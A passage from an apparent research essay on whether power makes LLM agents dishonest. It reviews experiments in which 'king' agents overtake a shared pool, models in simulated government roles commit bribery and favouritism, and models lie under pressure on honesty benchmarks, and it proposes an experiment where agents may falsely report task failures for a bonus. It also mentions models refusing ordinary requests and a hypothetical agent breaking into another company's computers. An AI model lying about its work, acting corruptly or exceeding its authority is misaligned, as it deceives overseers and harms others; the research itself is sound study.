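| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
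| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are large, but one explanation doesn't fit all the kings' behaviour. GPT-4o-mini's king took about 96% of what the others left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. The four agents earned about 42 points in total, compared with an average of 258 points each when they were equals. The king would have earned more by taking less, so its behaviour looks more like poor planning, or an imitation of greedy kings, than self-interest without penalties. Borah defined power by the rules rather than the titles, and tested the role labels separately, but the agents still had names such as "king" and "peasant".

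In the games that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, the king took very little at first and a large share in the last round. This is what we would expect if the penalty for greed falls as the game goes on. Taking a lot early shrinks the pool that the king will need later, but in the last round there are no future rounds to affect. If the others left $75 in that round, the king would earn 25 points by taking it all and 18.75 by leaving it for everyone to share.

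Taking more than a fair share in the game is selfish rather than dishonest, as it was in the human experiments with leaders and followers. Only the final version of the game allowed lying, and only the king could make the announcement. No weaker agent had the same chance to lie, so the game can't show whether power made lying more common.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave models government roles such as treasury, parliament or central bank under three political systems. Another model judged the transcripts for corruption, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of people who rated 200 of the passages. The raters' consensus was that 82% of the passages it flagged were corrupt, but it missed about a quarter of those they considered corrupt.

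They conclude that the political system affected corruption more than the choice of model did, except for models that were nearly always corrupt. Bribery, theft, favouritism or similar abuses appeared in 75% of GPT-5-mini's runs in a centralised communist system and 42% in a federal system with separate branches. The pattern was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 10% and 60%. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and a run counted as corrupt if it contained a single corrupt passage, so longer transcripts had more chances to be counted. Every agent also held office, so there was no powerless group for comparison.

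An incident outside the laboratory would have the same limitation. If an agent broke into another company's computers during a test, it would have exceeded its authority, but the incident would not show whether power was the cause, because nobody would have varied how much power the agent had.

### Capability is different from power

A more capable model doesn't necessarily have more power over others. A simple model that approves loans has power over every applicant, while a far more capable one in a sealed test controls nothing that people need. Studies that compare large and small models therefore can't show how power affects honesty.

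The best-known of these studies, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), first finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including inventing statistics and sticking to an earlier falsehood. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of the time readily lied under pressure.

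Later results on size are mixed. Vedanta and Kumaraguru tested four small Qwen models and report that corruption rose with size. Averaged over the three political systems, the share of corrupt runs was 60% for the model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 80% with 2 billion, 100% with 4 billion and 93% with 9 billion. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that a model's capability, if high enough, can outweigh the effect of the political system. But the largest Qwen model was corrupt slightly less often than the next largest, and the average was only 49% for GPT-5-mini and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are generally more capable than any of the four Qwen models.

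Capability could still make power more dangerous. A more capable agent may tell lies that are harder to detect, and may be better at recognising when a lie would benefit it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a way to test the second possibility. In one version of a game, the other player moves before the model sends its message, so a lie cannot affect the outcome. The test is whether models that reason better adjust their deception more in this version. If they do, more capable models come closer to lying only when they have something to gain.

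A model's willingness to help someone else gain power is also a separate matter from its honesty, since a model that refuses to help plan a coup might still lie about its own work. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. All of them refused to help with a power grab more often than they refused other kinds of requests. But models that often refused to help with power grabs also tended to refuse ordinary requests, so the differences between models partly reflect general caution.

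### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives the same model the same opportunity to lie while changing only its control over others. Modifying Borah's game would be the smallest step towards such a test. In the version for equals, researchers could let one ordinary agent see the true size of the pool and announce a figure to the rest. They could then compare its announcements with the king's, provided that both stood to gain the same amount from lying.

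A fuller experiment could use three copies of one model, with neutral names such as Agent A, that do routine office work. At the end, one agent reports how many of its ten tasks failed and gets a bonus if it claims that none did. The software makes exactly three fail, so claiming that none did is a lie. In the high-power version, the reporting agent also decides how much computing time the other two receive. In the low-power version, another agent decides how much the reporting agent receives. In the equal version, each agent automatically gets the same amount. The bonus is the same in all three versions and is unrelated to computing time.

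The researchers would also vary who checks the reports. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that an agent with more power will lie more.

| Explanation | Nobody can check | An independent auditor checks | The powerful agent controls the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power only removes penalties | No | No | Yes |
| Power weakens commitment to honesty | Yes | Yes, unless the penalty is heavy enough | Yes |
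| The agent imitates powerful people | Only if the role reminds it of them | Only if the role reminds it of them | Only if the role reminds it of them |
| Dishonest agents are more likely to get power | No | No | No |

Every entry in the last row is "no" because the researchers, not a market, would decide which copy got the power. The third column requires a comparison in which a weaker agent faces the independent auditor, because control of the auditor is part of the extra power.

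To make imitation less likely, the researchers should give an agent power through the tools it can use, without calling it a manager, and leave out any instruction to maximise earnings. It would also help to test several system prompts and neutral rewordings of each task, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) recommends, so that a result doesn't depend on one phrase.

The other side's ability to retaliate is also simple to vary. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses both the dictator game, where the recipient has to accept the offer, and the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject it. If the proposer also told the recipient how large the sum was, researchers could see whether a model lied more when the recipient couldn't reject the offer. They would need to account for the different gains from lying, because a proposer whose offer might be rejected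 has an extra reason to understate the sum.

Lying is easier to measure in machines than in people when researchers have a record of the true number of failures. About 290 runs per group would then be enough to detect a difference between lying rates of 30% and 20%, compared with about 1,470 people per group in a private coin-flip task. But 290 runs of one model are more like 290 decisions by one person than one decision by each of 290 people. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many models and kinds of work before drawing a general conclusion.

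The experiment would also cover only power held during a single run. A manager can change over ten years in her job, but a model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works. Holding power in one run can affect its decisions in later runs only through stored notes or further training. To test for lasting change, researchers could train some copies of a model in powerful roles and others in powerless ones, reward both for the same work, and then have every copy write the same report with no power and no auditor. If the copies trained in powerful roles lied more, that training would have changed them in a way that carried over to later tasks.
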